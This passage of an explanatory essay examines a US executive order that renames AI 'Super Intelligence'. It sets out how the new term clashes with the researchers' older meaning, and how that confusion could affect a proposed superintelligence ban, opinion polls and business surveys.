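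Legislators were already using the older meaning. On 23 September, six days before Trump signed the order, Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted to ban superintelligence, one type of AI, and create a department to oversee AI. At the start of December, Sanders declared AI a national emergency and again called for a ban on superintelligence, along with a pause in developing advanced AI.

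Consider a simple sentence of the kind that might appear in a summary of such a ban: "No company may develop superintelligence." Whether it covers a system depends on which meaning the reader has in mind:

| System | Researchers' meaning | The order's meaning | Lieu's exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| A spam filter | Allowed | Banned | Allowed |
| AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes | Allowed | Banned | Allowed |
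| GPT-6 Astra | Allowed | Banned | Open to dispute |
| A future system that far surpasses the best people in virtually every field | Banned | Banned | Banned |

If the term is used in the researchers' sense, the sentence forbids something that no company sells. It allows Astra, which couldn't meet Epoch's standard for an ordinary employee. In the order's sense, the sentence would cover email providers, banks that use programs to detect fraud and the makers of navigation apps, so it would close down much of the software industry.

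A court would be unlikely to make this mistake, because the order applies to documents other than statutes and Congress can define "superintelligence" however it likes in its own bill. The confusion is more likely in conversations, headlines, opinion polls and letters to legislators, which seldom include definitions. An opponent could describe the bill as a ban on all AI and cite the government's own vocabulary as support. A pollster who asked whether the government should ban superintelligence would not know whether respondents were thinking of ChatGPT or of a machine that doesn't exist yet.

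Spelling does not reliably distinguish the meanings. The order uses two capitalized words, while people in the technology industry usually write the term as one word. But nobody can hear the difference in a speech, and writers already mix the two forms. The summary of Dickey's article and Giella's account of what the order requires both use "superintelligence", as one word, for the government's term.

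On 6 November Trump wrote that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence (SI)". The abbreviation and the order's use of the term suggest that he meant AI, which many politicians support. A reader who knew only the researchers' older meaning would think he supported the much more radical step of building machines that far surpass people, which Sanders wants to outlaw.

The name can also affect how people think about the technology. Discussing the term on 4 December, Trump said, "Sometimes it might be too super," and added that some care was necessary. Though only one remark, it shows that the same word can suggest both power and danger. Langer and colleagues' results make it plausible that "Super Intelligence" will change how complex or trustworthy people think a system is, but they don't show whether it will make the public more enthusiastic or more afraid.

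The change could also disrupt surveys that track opinion or use over time. If a federal agency asks businesses whether they use "AI" one year and "SI" the next, a drop from 40% to 30% could mean that fewer businesses use the technology, or that some owners don't consider their software "super". The agency could find out by randomly asking half the businesses about "AI" and the other half about "SI". The difference between the two groups would measure the effect of the name, and the answers about "AI" would remain comparable with earlier years.

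### The case for the new name

The order's defenders can make a reasonable case against the old name. "Artificial" can mean "fake", and Goertzel also disliked the word, though for a different reason. A system that helps prove new theorems does more than imitate the mathematicians whose work it learned from. Guy Zidkia, the head of mylo AI, told Giella that adopting the new term acknowledges that more versatile programs are already replacing specialised ones.

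A name doesn't have to be literally accurate to be useful. "Atom" comes from a Greek word for something that cannot be cut, and physicists kept the name after learning to split atoms. "Artificial intelligence" already covered spam filters under federal law, so it is no vaguer than before as the government's name for the whole field.

Keeping the old definition was also sensible. If the order had suddenly introduced an untested one, agencies and companies might not have known which of their systems federal rules covered. Their legal duties stayed the same, and officials didn't have to rewrite thousands of old contracts and regulations.

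But the order's reasons are about "frontier systems", while its definition covers every AI system, including ones that have changed little since 2021. It would have been more accurate to keep "AI" for the field and use another name for the most capable models. Even then, "Super Intelligence" would have overstated what Astra can do.

The main damage is to the word "superintelligence". It was never exact, and companies had already loosened it by using it for personal assistants and medical programs. Still, listeners could tell that the speaker meant something far beyond present machines. Federal officials no longer have a short word for such machines, while members of Congress are proposing to ban them. Officials can still use a longer description, such as "AI that outperforms the best experts in virtually every field", which nobody would confuse with ordinary software like a spam filter.
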